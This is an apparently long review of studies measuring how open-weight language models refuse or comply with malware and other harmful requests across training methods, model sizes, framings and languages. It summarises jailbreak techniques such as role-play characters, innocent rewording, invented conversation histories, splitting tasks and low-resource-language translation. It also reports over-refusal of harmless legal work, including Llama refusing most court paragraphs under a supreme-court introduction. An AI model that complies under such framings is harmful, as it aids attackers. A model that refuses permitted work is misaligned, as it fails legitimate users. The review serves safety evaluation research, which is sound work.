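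Those percentages understate compliance because they exclude harmful answers that came with a warning. Models were most likely to give such answers to requests for keyloggers and for ways to avoid antivirus software, so counting only answers without a warning would make the models look considerably better at refusing these requests than they are.

A study that counts only flat refusals can also make the same models look worse than they are. Google's Gemma 2 models rarely refused outright, but they also rarely gave harmful information. They usually declined the harmful part of a request and offered something harmless instead, such as general information on the subject.

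### What training does to refusal

An earlier malware experiment shows that training can affect refusals much more than size does. In *Red-Teaming Code LLMs for Malware Generation*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ionescu (June 2024) gave 16 models a set of malware prompts three times each, for 465 answers per model. CodeGemma, a Google coding model with 7 billion parameters, refused 404 times (87%). StarCoder2, a coding model with 15 billion parameters, never refused, giving 453 harmful answers without a warning and 12 with one.

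Ionescu attributes the difference to how the developers trained the models. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma's training data and then taught the model to decline harmful requests. StarCoder2's developers removed known malware from its training data but did little else to make it safe. The thesis and RMCBench's average refusal rate of 28.71% are now mostly of historical interest. Refusal rates for individual models range from 0% to almost 90%, so the average is a poor guide to how often any one model refuses.

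Wang and colleagues studied later stages of training, including preference tuning, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. They examined a common method, direct preference optimisation, and found that models trained with it usually had attack success rates 10% to 40% higher than versions without it. The tuned models often began by refusing and then answered anyway. The researchers argue that the training makes refusals less likely in general because most of the pairs reward helpfulness and few involve harmful requests.

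For plain requests, the evidence is thinner than that range suggests. The results include three pairs of models that can be compared with and without preference tuning. With tuning, the attack success rate rose from 19% to 46% for MiniCPM 2B and from 41% to 51% for H2O-Danube2, but stayed at about 60% for the older H2O-Danube. Microsoft used the same method on Phi-4-mini, which gave harmful answers to only 14% of plain questions, so preference tuning is not harmful in itself. Its effect probably depends on whether the preference pairs include enough good refusals.

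The evidence against careless distillation is stronger. Distillation trains a small "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models this way, using its reasoning model R1 as the teacher. Yi and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter student built on Llama gave harmful answers to 47% of plain questions, compared with 6% for Meta's own Llama 3 8B. In the later study, the rates for students built on Qwen were 27% with 1.5 billion parameters and 51% with 7 billion. These students nearly always began their written reasoning by treating the harmful question as an ordinary problem to work out.

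Adding safety examples to the distillation data seems to prevent most successful attacks. Wang and colleagues tested two other 1.5-billion-parameter students, STAR1 and RealSafe-R1, whose training included reasoning about harmful requests. Their average attack success rates across all 12 ways of asking were 6.7% and 1.6%, compared with 28.9% for DeepSeek's student of the same size. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to refuse reliably, but these rates don't measure usefulness, because a model that refused everything would score even better.

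Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights so that it fits on ordinary computers, appears to do little damage to safety. Wang and colleagues tried three methods on Qwen2.5 models and found slightly lower attack success rates, with the best method reducing the average by 15.9%. Yi and colleagues found no clear harm in one model of the series. These results are reassuring because most of the exposed hosts in the SentinelLABS scan held 4-bit copies. But the reductions Wang and colleagues found were largest against jailbreaks that add a computer-generated string of characters to the request, and rounding may just stop those strings from working. Neither study shows that a quantised model is better at refusing a plain request.

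Nearly all of these comparisons use models that companies had already released, and Wang and colleagues warn that even models from one family often differ in ways their developers haven't disclosed. A proper experiment would train the same model several times, changing one factor each time. The distillation results come closest, since they agree in direction across several models with similar origins.

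### Whether larger models refuse more

In Wang and colleagues' headline result, the rank correlation between a model's size and its average attack success rate was 0.11, too close to zero to be meaningful. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether models that rank higher on one quantity also rank higher on another. The result seems to contradict the common expectation that larger models are safer.

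However, that average mostly reflects jailbreaks. For plain requests alone, the correlation was −0.21, so larger models did slightly better, though the result could easily be due to chance. Some jailbreaks worked better on larger models. Wang and colleagues think this is because the smallest models often can't follow an elaborate prompt and give an irrelevant answer, which counts as safe.

Comparisons within model families give mixed results. The table shows each model's attack success rate on plain questions, including two larger models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, that the team added for comparison.

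| Family | Attack success rate, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 36% (0.6 billion), 24% (1.7 billion), 23% (4 billion), 20% (14 billion) |
| StableLM 2 | 76% and 61% (two versions with 1.6 billion), 19% (12 billion) |
| PhoneLM | 56% (0.5 billion), 34% (1.5 billion) |
| H2O-Danube3 | 63% (0.5 billion), 49% (4 billion) |
| Llama 3.2 | 21% (1 billion), 27% (3 billion) |
| SmolLM | 49% (135 million), 69% (360 million), 71% (1.7 billion) |

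StableLM 2 shows the most striking improvement with size, which Wang and colleagues emphasize. SmolLM shows the opposite trend. Its smallest version may have been too weak to answer many of the questions, but the published rates don't distinguish inability from refusal. The Qwen3 rates fall steadily with size, but most of the improvement comes between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Going from 4 to 14 billion lowers the rate by only 3 points, well within the margin of error.

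A model's general ability predicts how often it refuses plain requests much better than its size does. Wang and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on MMLU, a test covering dozens of school and university subjects. For plain requests the correlation was −0.71, so models with higher scores tended to give fewer harmful answers. Models trained on more text also tended to give fewer harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.49.

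The correlations between ability and refusal don't show that knowledge makes a model refuse, because a developer who can afford to train a model on more text can probably also afford more refusal training. The correlations also look more certain than they are, because the 59 models aren't all independent. Seven are TinyLlama models, all from the same developers and all fairly weak. For requests built on elaborate jailbreaks, the relationship was sometimes reversed, with more able models refusing less often, so a high exam score doesn't guarantee safety in general.

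Al-Kaswan and colleagues reported that larger models were safer, which looks like the opposite conclusion, but the relationship they found was weak. Across models with 3 billion to several hundred billion parameters, the linear correlation between size and harmful answers without a warning was −0.27, and between size and refusals it was 0.21. Squaring the first shows that size accounts for about 7% of the variation between models in harmful answers without a warning. Both correlations cover all 509 prompts, including many about copyright, and not just the ones on malware.

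The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest. On requests without jailbreaks, both found a weak tendency for larger models to give fewer harmful answers. Ionescu also found a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (0.11) between model size and refusal of malware requests. In that test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did worse than the 8-billion-parameter version. Ionescu helped develop the prompts for the later study, so the two Delft results are not fully independent.

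Larger models are not always safer. In Al-Kaswan and colleagues' ranking of all 70 models by harmful answers without a warning, the two safest were the versions of Gemma 2 with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion came fifteenth. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that size may matter only indirectly, because organisations that can afford to train very large models can also afford to spend more on safety. A person choosing between two small models would learn more from who trained them, and how, than from the number of parameters.

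In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. They measured how often each model answered harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless ones, using four collections of prompts and more than 7 million responses. Models from the same family behaved similarly across sizes and generations. The statistical support for this is weak, because there were only a few generations to compare and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

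More usefully, they found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two kinds of error. The following rates come from OR-Bench, which consists mainly of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
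| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5, which has about the same number of parameters, did well on both measures, so a small model can be safe without refusing many harmless prompts. DeepSeek's model again answered many harmful prompts, which is consistent with the earlier results on distillation.

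None of the four collections in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit is specifically about malware, and two are mainly about how models discuss groups of people, so Qwen2.5 might do worse on requests for malicious code. The audit's two judge models also disagreed much more about which answers were harmful than about which harmless prompts a model had refused, so the second column of the table is more reliable than the third.

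### Models that refuse to explain but agree to write code

Most of the evidence so far concerns questions that a model answers in words, but coding models may refuse to explain an attack and still write the software for it. In Young and Moody's unpublished tests of thirteen coding models, the refusal rates for explanations and for software differed by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

This may be the most important result about plain malware requests, but Young and Moody give it in a single sentence of a review on another topic. The surrounding argument makes sense only if they meant that the models refuse code requests at much lower rates, but the sentence says "complying with", which would mean that the models were safer with code. Their paper on the prompt bank, also from May 2026, does not report how coding models respond and leaves that to "separate downstream work".

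The size of the gap between refusals of requests for explanations and requests for code matters as much as its direction. If a model refuses 95% of requests for explanations, it would still refuse about 90% of code requests with a gap of 4.5 points, but only about 23% with a gap of 71.8 points. A model with the larger gap would pass a safety test made up of questions, yet write malware for most people who asked. Without the names of the thirteen models, nobody can tell which gap is more typical, or how many of the models are small enough to run at home.

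There is some reason to believe that a gap exists, because a model will get much less practice at refusing programming tasks if developers take most of their examples for refusal training from general collections of harmful questions. StarCoder2, a coding model, was released with no tendency to refuse at all. But CodeGemma refused most malware prompts, and the three coding models in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' ranking came 20th, 49th and 62nd out of 70, among the general-purpose models. Training a model on code does not by itself seem to make it less likely to refuse.

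Young and Moody argue that coding models should meet a higher standard than ordinary chat models, because complying once can produce a program that works as written. The argument is sound for a model that can write working malware, but how far it applies to a model with one or two billion parameters depends on whether its code would run.

### What an answer from a weak model is worth

An attack success rate counts all harmful answers equally, but those from the weakest models are often poor. Wang and colleagues measured how much of each harmful answer consisted of repeated three-word sequences. The share was above 40% for most model families in the weaker group, including about 80% for Dolly, a 2023 model from Databricks. It was below 5% for the two larger models the team added for comparison.

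The researchers also read some of the answers. When they asked a TinyLlama model how to injure someone, it repeated one generic suggestion instead of giving any detail. The classifier counted this as a success. The model hadn't refused, but an attacker would have learned nothing from the answer. Automatic measures of fluency didn't catch the problem because repetitive text is very predictable and therefore scores as coherent.

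This changes how worrying the 37.3% should be. Many of the models that answer most plain requests give answers of little use, while the stronger models refuse more often but write better answers when they comply. In the same study, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek's small model produced readable harmful text without much repetition. Coherent answers to one request in five may be more useful to an attacker than repetitive answers to three in four, particularly since an attacker with a private copy of the model can keep asking.

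It is hard to discount malware answers for poor quality, because Wang and colleagues measured repetition, vocabulary and readability, none of which shows whether a program works. Good code is often repetitive, and a fluent explanation can be wrong. The limit of 512 tokens would also have cut off any long program. Al-Kaswan and colleagues state that they measured willingness, so their results count broken code the same as working code. Testing whether the code works would require running it safely in isolation, which neither team did.

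Small models' weak coding ability probably limits the danger of their compliance less than it used to. The models in the 59-model study date from April 2023 to April 2025, and the study was published about a year and a half after the newest of them. Newer small models are likely to write better code, so a similar compliance rate today would be more dangerous. Among mid-sized models, weak coding ability may already offer little protection for some tasks, as the success of the NYU ransomware prototype with gpt-oss-20b suggests.

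## Requests presented as education, professional work or role-play

A person who gets a refusal can send the same request again, saying it is for a class or a job, or making it as a character in a story. This framing changes the stated purpose or setting but not the technical content. A model may answer one version and refuse the other, even though ransomware written for a lesson would still lock files.

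### Why a stated purpose changes the answer

Unlike a college, which can check a student's identity before teaching them to pick locks, a language model can't check anything about the person typing, so it has to infer their intent from words that anyone could have written.

Those words still carry some information. Many people who ask how ransomware spreads are students, administrators or journalists, and developers train their models to help them. How much a stated purpose should count depends on who tends to state it:

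odds that the user is legitimate after the claim = odds before the claim × (share of legitimate users who make the claim / share of malicious users who make it)

Suppose that legitimate and malicious users send a request equally often, so the odds that a sender is legitimate are 1 to 1. If 30% of legitimate users mention a security job and 10% of malicious users do, the claim raises those odds to 3 to 1. Once malicious users learn that the claim works and make it just as often, it no longer changes the odds. If they make it more often than legitimate users, who may see no reason to explain themselves, it becomes evidence of bad intent.

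Models probably don't work out these odds, but training could lead them to respond as if they did. A claim to be a professional could make a model more willing to help if its training examples included many professionals who deserved an answer. The same claim could make another model less willing if its examples included many false credentials used to get past refusals. Role-play complicates this further because instruction tuning teaches a model to do what the user asks, including staying in character.

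### Malware requests in other words

The most detailed evidence on malware comes from MalwareBench. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 320 requests for malicious code by hand, with aims such as stealing information or disabling a service. They reworded each one using 11 methods published by other researchers, producing 3,520 more prompts, and tested 29 models, 19 of them open. Only some of the rewordings change the framing, while others disguise the request technically, which mainly tests whether a model recognises it at all.

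According to the paper's abstract, the average refusal rate fell 21 points, from 60.93% for plain requests to 39.92% after rewording. The paper's tables show a smaller fall, from 61.12% to 49.65%, but these averages aren't comparable because the first covers only 12 models and the second covers all 29. The same 12 models refused 53.5% of the reworded prompts, so their average refusal rate fell by less than 8 points.

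That calculation probably understates the effect, because the refusal rates for reworded prompts are averages over three judge models of unequal quality. GPT-4o agreed with human experts about 90% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal. GPT-4o-mini agreed only 74% of the time, and its disagreements were mostly answers that it labelled as refusals and the experts did not. By GPT-4o's labels alone, the 12 models refused 48.8% of the reworded prompts, a fall of about 12 points. This is an estimate, because Li and colleagues don't say which judge labelled the answers to the plain requests, but it is a better estimate than the 21 points in the abstract.

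An attacker also wouldn't face the average refusal rate over all 11 rewordings, because they would avoid the two that were refused more than 70% of the time, which is more often than the plain requests. Three others are close to what an ordinary person might try. Across all 29 models, the refusal rate was 32% when the request was restated in innocent terms, 49% when it came with persuasive reasons, and 51% when it was set in a fictional scenario.

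The table gives refusal rates for seven of the smaller open models. Li and colleagues published plain rates for only two of them.

| Model | Plain request | Innocent terms | Persuasive reasons | Fictional scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 54% | 31% | 49% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 22% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Not published | 29% | 51% | 47% |
| WizardCoder 15B | Not published | 13% | 14% | 23% |
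| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | Not published | 18% | 29% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Not published | 22% | 31% | 38% |
| WizardCoder 33B | Not published | 30% | 37% | 44% |

Innocent terms worked best on every model in the table. Besides adding a purpose, this rewording removes the words that made the request sound harmful. The one reworded request that Li and colleagues print in full reads like a routine task for a network administrator, and a model that answered it would arguably have done nothing wrong. Some of the "failures" in that column are therefore probably reasonable answers to ambiguous requests.

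Llama 3 8B's refusal rate ranged from 19% to nearly 100%, depending on how the prompt was reworded. It refused requests in a fictional scenario more often than plain ones. Because some rewordings raised the rate and others lowered it, the model refused 53% of all reworded prompts, almost the same as its rate for plain ones.

The table leaves out the weakest models because their refusal rates are hard to believe. StarCoder2 15B supposedly refused 47% of the reworded prompts, although it never refused in Ionescu's malware test. Among the judges, GPT-4o classified 41% of StarCoder2's answers as refusals and GPT-4o-mini classified 74%. Li and colleagues note that small models often produce irrelevant text, and the judges probably mistook much of it for refusal.

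Even without any rewording, the 12 models refused detailed requests more often than vague ones. They refused 67% of the plain requests that described specific features of the malware and 47% of those that asked for something more general. A vague request may be harder to recognise as harmful because it gives a model less evidence of what the user wants.

### Role-play and fictional characters

*Evaluating Roleplay Jailbreak Vulnerability and Defense in Open-Source LLMs*, by Gurung, Ghimire and colleagues, compares different kinds of character across six open models, which MalwareBench doesn't do. It is a report by five master's students at Aalborg University, so it deserves less weight than a published study, but its design is sensible. The students wrote three role-play versions of each of the 520 prompts in AdvBench: one with an instructor or expert, one built around a story, and one in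 the voice of a formal institution. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The table gives attack success rates, so higher numbers are worse.

| Model | Plain | Instructor | Story | Institution | Role-play average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 36.5% | 87.5% | 90.6% | 82.5% | 86.9% |
| Falcon 11B | 81.2% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.2% | 83.1% | 87.1% | 75.2% | 81.8% |
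| Llama 2 7B | 25.6% | 8.5% | 40.0% | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.8% | 0.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 22.8% | 15.8% | 26.9% | 26.5% | 23.1% |

The students conclude that role-play made every model less safe, and that the instructor and story versions were generally the most dangerous. The averages support the first claim, though only barely for Llama 2 13B and Phi-3-mini. The second doesn't hold for the three models in the lower half of the table, where presenting the request as instruction cut the attack success rate below the plain rate, by two thirds for Llama 2 7B. These models may have refused more often or taught a harmless lesson instead.

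The students attribute the differences between models to safety training, which Meta and Microsoft document in some detail for Llama 2 and Phi-3. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the evidence that training matters more than size.

The largest jump in the table, for Falcon 7B, is the least certain. The students checked 50 answers per model by hand, and the judge's labels for Falcon 7B agreed with theirs much less than for any other model (a kappa of 0.49, compared with at least 0.81). The rates for plain requests also look rather high. Yi and colleagues, using the same judge, measured 1% for Phi-3-mini, compared with the students' 23%. The students ran 4-bit copies, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The comparison between framings is more reliable than the absolute rates, because everything else in the set-up stayed the same. Only 363 of the 1,560 role-play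 prompts concerned computer security, so the results are about harmful requests in general.

All six models are old by now, and newer ones refuse plain requests better, but that doesn't guarantee any resistance to role-play, as a small, informal experiment in 2026 showed. A researcher gave 30 general harmful prompts to six recent models from the French company Mistral and scored the answers for harm from 0 to 1. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral from December 2025 refused 77% of the plain prompts, and the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions did about as badly. The later Mistral Small from March 2026 and Mistral Medium 3.5 from May refused 93% to 97%, about as many as similar models from other companies.

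The researcher then asked the models to answer as various fictional or historical characters. Harm scores for all six Mistral models rose to between 0.45 and 0.51. The two newest models' scores had been near zero and rose by more than 0.4. Playing villains raised the Mistral models' scores most, but playing heroes also raised them. Five open models from other companies, with 8 to 26 billion parameters, averaged about 0.04 with the same characters. The highest score among them was 0.17, for Qwen3 8B playing cartoon villains.

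With only 30 prompts, the refusal rates for plain requests are rough, but the effect of the characters is much too large to be due to chance, and it appeared in every Mistral model. Mistral seems to have trained its newer models to refuse harmful requests in their usual form, but the improvement didn't extend to requests in character. A test that used only plain requests would have shown the improvement and missed this weakness.

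### When naming a profession backfires

Work on small models in criminal law suggests that professional framing can also make them refuse harmless requests, so developers can't correct for framing simply by training models to be more suspicious. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime. They sent each prompt alone, after a sentence that claimed to come from a defence lawyer, and after one that claimed to come from legal counsel at a national supreme court. They also tried a well-known kind of role-play that tells the model its restrictions no longer apply. The table shows how often each model refused in English, and every refusal was a mistake because the prompts were harmless.

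| Model | No introduction | Defence lawyer | Supreme court counsel | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Naming a legal role increased refusals in all four models, though only slightly in Qwen3. Role-play nearly quadrupled refusals by Llama, made no clear difference to Gemma or Qwen3, and increased refusals by Apertus, but by less than a lawyer's polite introduction did.

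Kucherenko and colleagues summarise the effect of the legal roles as a 2- to 20-fold increase in refusals. That range describes the stronger results; in the English averages above, the largest increase is about 2.6-fold and several are below 2-fold. Increases near the top of the range occur for Apertus in French, where the supreme court introduction raised refusals from 1.4% to 25.1%, and for some individual subjects that had very few refusals to begin with.

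The effect also appeared with real documents. The team asked the models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of facts in judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, an ordinary task for a legal assistant. With English text, Llama refused 18.8% of the paragraphs without an introduction and 69% with the supreme court introduction. Gemma and Qwen3 refused almost none either way. If a court had chosen Llama and followed the usual advice to tell the model about its role, the model would have refused much of this work.

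It is less clear that the claim of authority itself causes the refusals. When the researchers reworded their introductions, refusals stayed well above the level without an introduction, so the effect doesn't depend on one exact phrase. But they didn't try an irrelevant introduction of the same length and formality, which might have had some of the same effect. A mention of courts and clients could also make a prompt about violence look more like a real case, and so more serious.

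These results don't contradict those from MalwareBench or Aalborg, because they concern different requests. In an earlier version of the paper, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that they did not test genuinely harmful prompts. The same introduction might make a model refuse more of those as well, which would improve safety. Or it might make the model refuse lawyers while helping attackers who use a different story.

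Across these studies, whether a model refuses can depend heavily on words that have no bearing on the technical content, and the framing alone doesn't predict the direction of the change. Instruction made Falcon 7B much less safe and Llama 2 7B safer. Role-play bypassed the refusals of Mistral's newest models and made Llama 3.1 refuse harmless questions. A refusal rate measured with one framing is therefore a poor guide to the rate with another, even for the same model. A useful test would give a model the same harmful and harmless requests under several framings and report the results for each framing separately.

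This also means that honest users can't rely on an explanation to help them. The ordinary vocabulary of security professionals' work can also trigger refusals.

### How earlier messages move the boundary

Earlier messages in a conversation also frame a request, because the model reads them along with the latest one. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 3R-Bench to measure this effect, using 150 real questions from a public forum for security professionals. Three experts sorted the questions into equal groups of benign, ambiguous and high-risk. The team tested eight models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. None is a small or mid-sized open-weight model, so the results show what can happen but not how often it happens in models of that size.

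In one experiment, the researchers preceded each of the 50 ambiguous questions with an invented exchange in which the assistant had already answered or refused the same question twice. Across the eight models, the full compliance rate was 75.3% with no history, 57.8% after invented refusals and 81.0% after invented answers. The question was identical each time, so a consistent model would have treated it the same way, although complying with an ambiguous question isn't necessarily a failure.

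Counting only refusals would have missed most of the drop in full compliance. After the invented refusals, the models gave 70 fewer fully compliant answers out of 400, but refused only 26 more times. Most of the remaining change was to partial help that left out the practical details.

The history affected compliance even when it concerned a different subject. In a smaller test with 20 questions, compliance was 42% after invented refusals, 68% after an invented answer to an unrelated password question, and 77% after an invented answer to the question itself. Earlier answers seem to influence how readily models comply. The history had less effect on clear-cut questions, and the models still answered 397 of 400 benign questions after invented refusals.

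Anyone with a private copy of a model can easily invent such a history, but we don't know how much it would affect a small model's responses. The most relevant model in the study is perhaps Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters. It already complied with 48 of the 50 ambiguous questions without a history, and adding one hardly changed its behavior.

In a second experiment by Yang and colleagues, models were less likely to comply when led towards a harmful request in small steps, contrary to what many people assume. The dialogues went from an explanation of a task to its feasibility and then to a limited demonstration, before the user asked for another version. On 75 questions from all three categories, compliance was 74.2% when the models got the question directly and 57.2% after the dialogue.

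The models again changed in opposite directions, which the average does not show. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliant answers fell from 67 to 20 and MiniMax M2.5's from 46 to 15, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 44 to 59. Part of Sol's increase may be due to its provider, which blocked 19 of the direct questions and none of the dialogues. Among answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that remained compliant. This suggests that some models recognized the purpose of the combined steps. But compliance with benign questions also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180, so some models may just have become more cautious in general. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) similarly reports that refusals became more common over the course of harmless 20-turn conversations.

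### Judging the technical content instead

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) opens with two requests for the same actions under different introductions. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, argue that a refusal policy should ignore the introduction and rate what the answer would do, so that the model doesn't have to guess at intent.

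They propose two ratings for harm, two for benefit to defenders, and one for technical complexity, which bears on both. To illustrate the ratings, they give the example of a user who asks a model to review the settings that direct traffic to an organisation's website and email, and to suggest standard protections against forgery.

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the example |
|---|---|---|
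| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user had bad intentions | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Practitioner, with roughly 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve security | Significant |
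| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users send such a request | Quite uncommon |

The ratings would be the same if the user claimed to be a student, a consultant or a fictional character. The method's main attraction is that attackers gain no advantage from a good story, and honest lawyers or engineers aren't penalized for explaining who they are.

Each organisation has to decide how much risk to accept, so the ratings alone don't determine what the model should do. Linder and colleagues sketch three policies, two of which allow this request. The strictest prohibits it because that policy considers only offensive risk and defensive benefit, and requires the risk to be low. It doesn't consider how little the answer would contribute to an attack. The researchers acknowledge that this policy is too restrictive, but the example shows that a content-based rule can still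 block a plainly defensive request.

Producing the framework's ratings is also a practical problem. Linder and colleagues used human experts, who sometimes disagreed about how much expertise a task required. They describe the ratings of expected frequency as highly subjective, since experts judge by the places they have worked. A deployed system would need a model to do the rating, and they haven't built or tested one. That model could itself be sensitive to framing unless its training prevents this. The evidence for the framework is a set of worked examples, so nobody yet knows whether it would reduce the effect of framing on a small model.

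Ignoring intent also has a drawback, because a security test and a break-in may have identical technical content and often differ only in permission. Linder and colleagues suggest giving more access to users whose identity a provider has verified. A hosted service could do that, but a private copy of a model has no provider to verify its users. Innocent rewording is also a problem for the method, because an expert who rates only content will probably rate a request as routine administration if it reads that way and no longer mentions anything harmful.

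The framework's most serious limit is that it rates one request at a time. An attacker can divide a job into parts that each contribute little and have an ordinary use, and every part may pass. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where checking individual requests wasn't enough. They call their framework necessary but not sufficient, and recommend combining it with controls that assess many requests together.

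In the step-by-step dialogues in 3R-Bench, most of the models became more cautious as the steps accumulated, but those dialogues contained the original request in full and kept all the steps in one conversation. The result may not apply when an attacker divides up a job. The attacker would leave out the overall aim and could start a new conversation for each part. The operator of a hosted service could still find the pattern in its logs, but a model on someone's own computer would receive only the current part.

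## How refusal rates differ between languages

Developers train and test refusals mainly in English, but people all over the world download the models. A model that refuses a request in English may not refuse the same request in Somali or Latvian. The refusal gap is the refusal rate in English minus the rate in the other language. A wide gap is most worrying if the model helps with the requests it refuses only in English. In some languages, it mostly produces nonsense instead. Nearly all the evidence concerns harmful requests in general, of which malware is only a small part.

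### Somali

Somali has 15 to 20 million native speakers but little text for training language models. For *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026), a native speaker, translated 100 harmful English prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench into Somali, then tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on both versions. The models ran locally at temperature 0, with a short English system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, and gave one answer to each prompt. A Claude model labelled most of the answers, and Dahir labelled the 34 that it declined to judge.

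| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Refusal gap (95% interval) | Complied in English | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 93 (88 to 98) | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 78 (68 to 87) | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 71 (61 to 80) | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 40 (31 to 50) | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The gaps, which range from 40 to 93 percentage points, are far too large to be due to chance, but they are a poor measure of how much harmful help the models gave. Of the 400 Somali answers, 303 were not refusals, but 273 of those were unclear and only 30 were compliant, compared with 21 in English. Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, has the second-largest gap but complied less often in Somali than in English.

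The small rise in compliance for Llama and Gemma is probably real. Neither model complied with any English prompt, so every change between the two languages was towards compliance in Somali. By McNemar's test, the chances of splits as uneven as 12 to 0 and 10 to 0 are about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 if language makes no difference. These two models are therefore somewhat more likely to give harmful help to a Somali speaker than to an English speaker, but by 10 to 12 percentage points rather than 40 to 93.

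Most of that help was poor. Dahir reread the 30 compliant answers and found only nine coherent passages in Somali, all from Gemma, which also refused the most Somali prompts. The rest included short assertions, ungrammatical or repetitive text, and technical passages that mixed languages and contained a lot of code.

To find out whether the models could use Somali at all, Dahir then gave them 50 harmless Somali prompts.

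| Model | On topic | Helpful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 32% | 4% |
| Aya 23 8B | 22% | 2% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Llama and Qwen usually replied in something that looked like Somali, but almost never answered the question. Their unclear answers to harmful prompts are therefore largely what they produce for any Somali prompt, and their refusal gaps partly measure how poorly they handle the language. Aya, oddly, refused a third of the harmless prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones. This may be partly because Dahir labelled the whole harmless set by hand, while the judge model labelled most of the harmful set.

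Dahir alone translated the prompts, labelled the control and checked the judge. Dahir agreed with the judge on all 74 answers checked, but could see the judge's labels while checking. The English prompts are also well known, so the models may have been trained on them, which would make the English refusal rate higher than it would be for new requests. Neither problem could plausibly explain a 93-point gap, though together they might inflate it.

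Fifteen of the 100 prompt pairs concerned cybersecurity, and their average gap was 0.70, almost the same as the average for all prompts. Across categories, the average gap ranged from 0.53 for misinformation to 0.80 for privacy. The cybersecurity figure is rough because it is based on only 15 pairs. The category also mixes malware with break-ins and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The paper doesn't report label counts for this category, so it doesn't show whether any of the four models wrote malware in response to a Somali request.

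### Languages the models know better

A model may be more dangerous in a language it knows a little better, because it can answer the request. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models, four of them open-weight, on 200 plain HarmBench requests in ten languages. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o labelled unsafe. The rest include refusals and invalid answers. Llama 3.1 70B is too large to count as mid-sized but is included for comparison.

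| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.5% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Spanish | 16.0% | 5.0% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| German | 17.0% | 4.5% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| Chinese | 12.0% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Arabic | 15.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| Turkish | 26.5% | 12.5% | 46.5% | 28.0% |
| Korean | 20.0% | 6.5% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
| Bengali | 44.5% | 15.5% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
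| Swahili | 17.0% | 39.5% | 45.0% | 33.0% |
| Telugu | 47.5% | 35.5% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

Atil and colleagues describe English as the safest language for the open models. On these requests, that is true of three of the four models. The exception is Llama 3.1 70B, which gave unsafe answers much less often in Spanish than in English. Several of the differences among widely used languages are too small to be meaningful with 200 prompts. For example, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers 11.5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese. The differences are larger at the bottom of the table, where Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers nine times as often in Bengali as in English.

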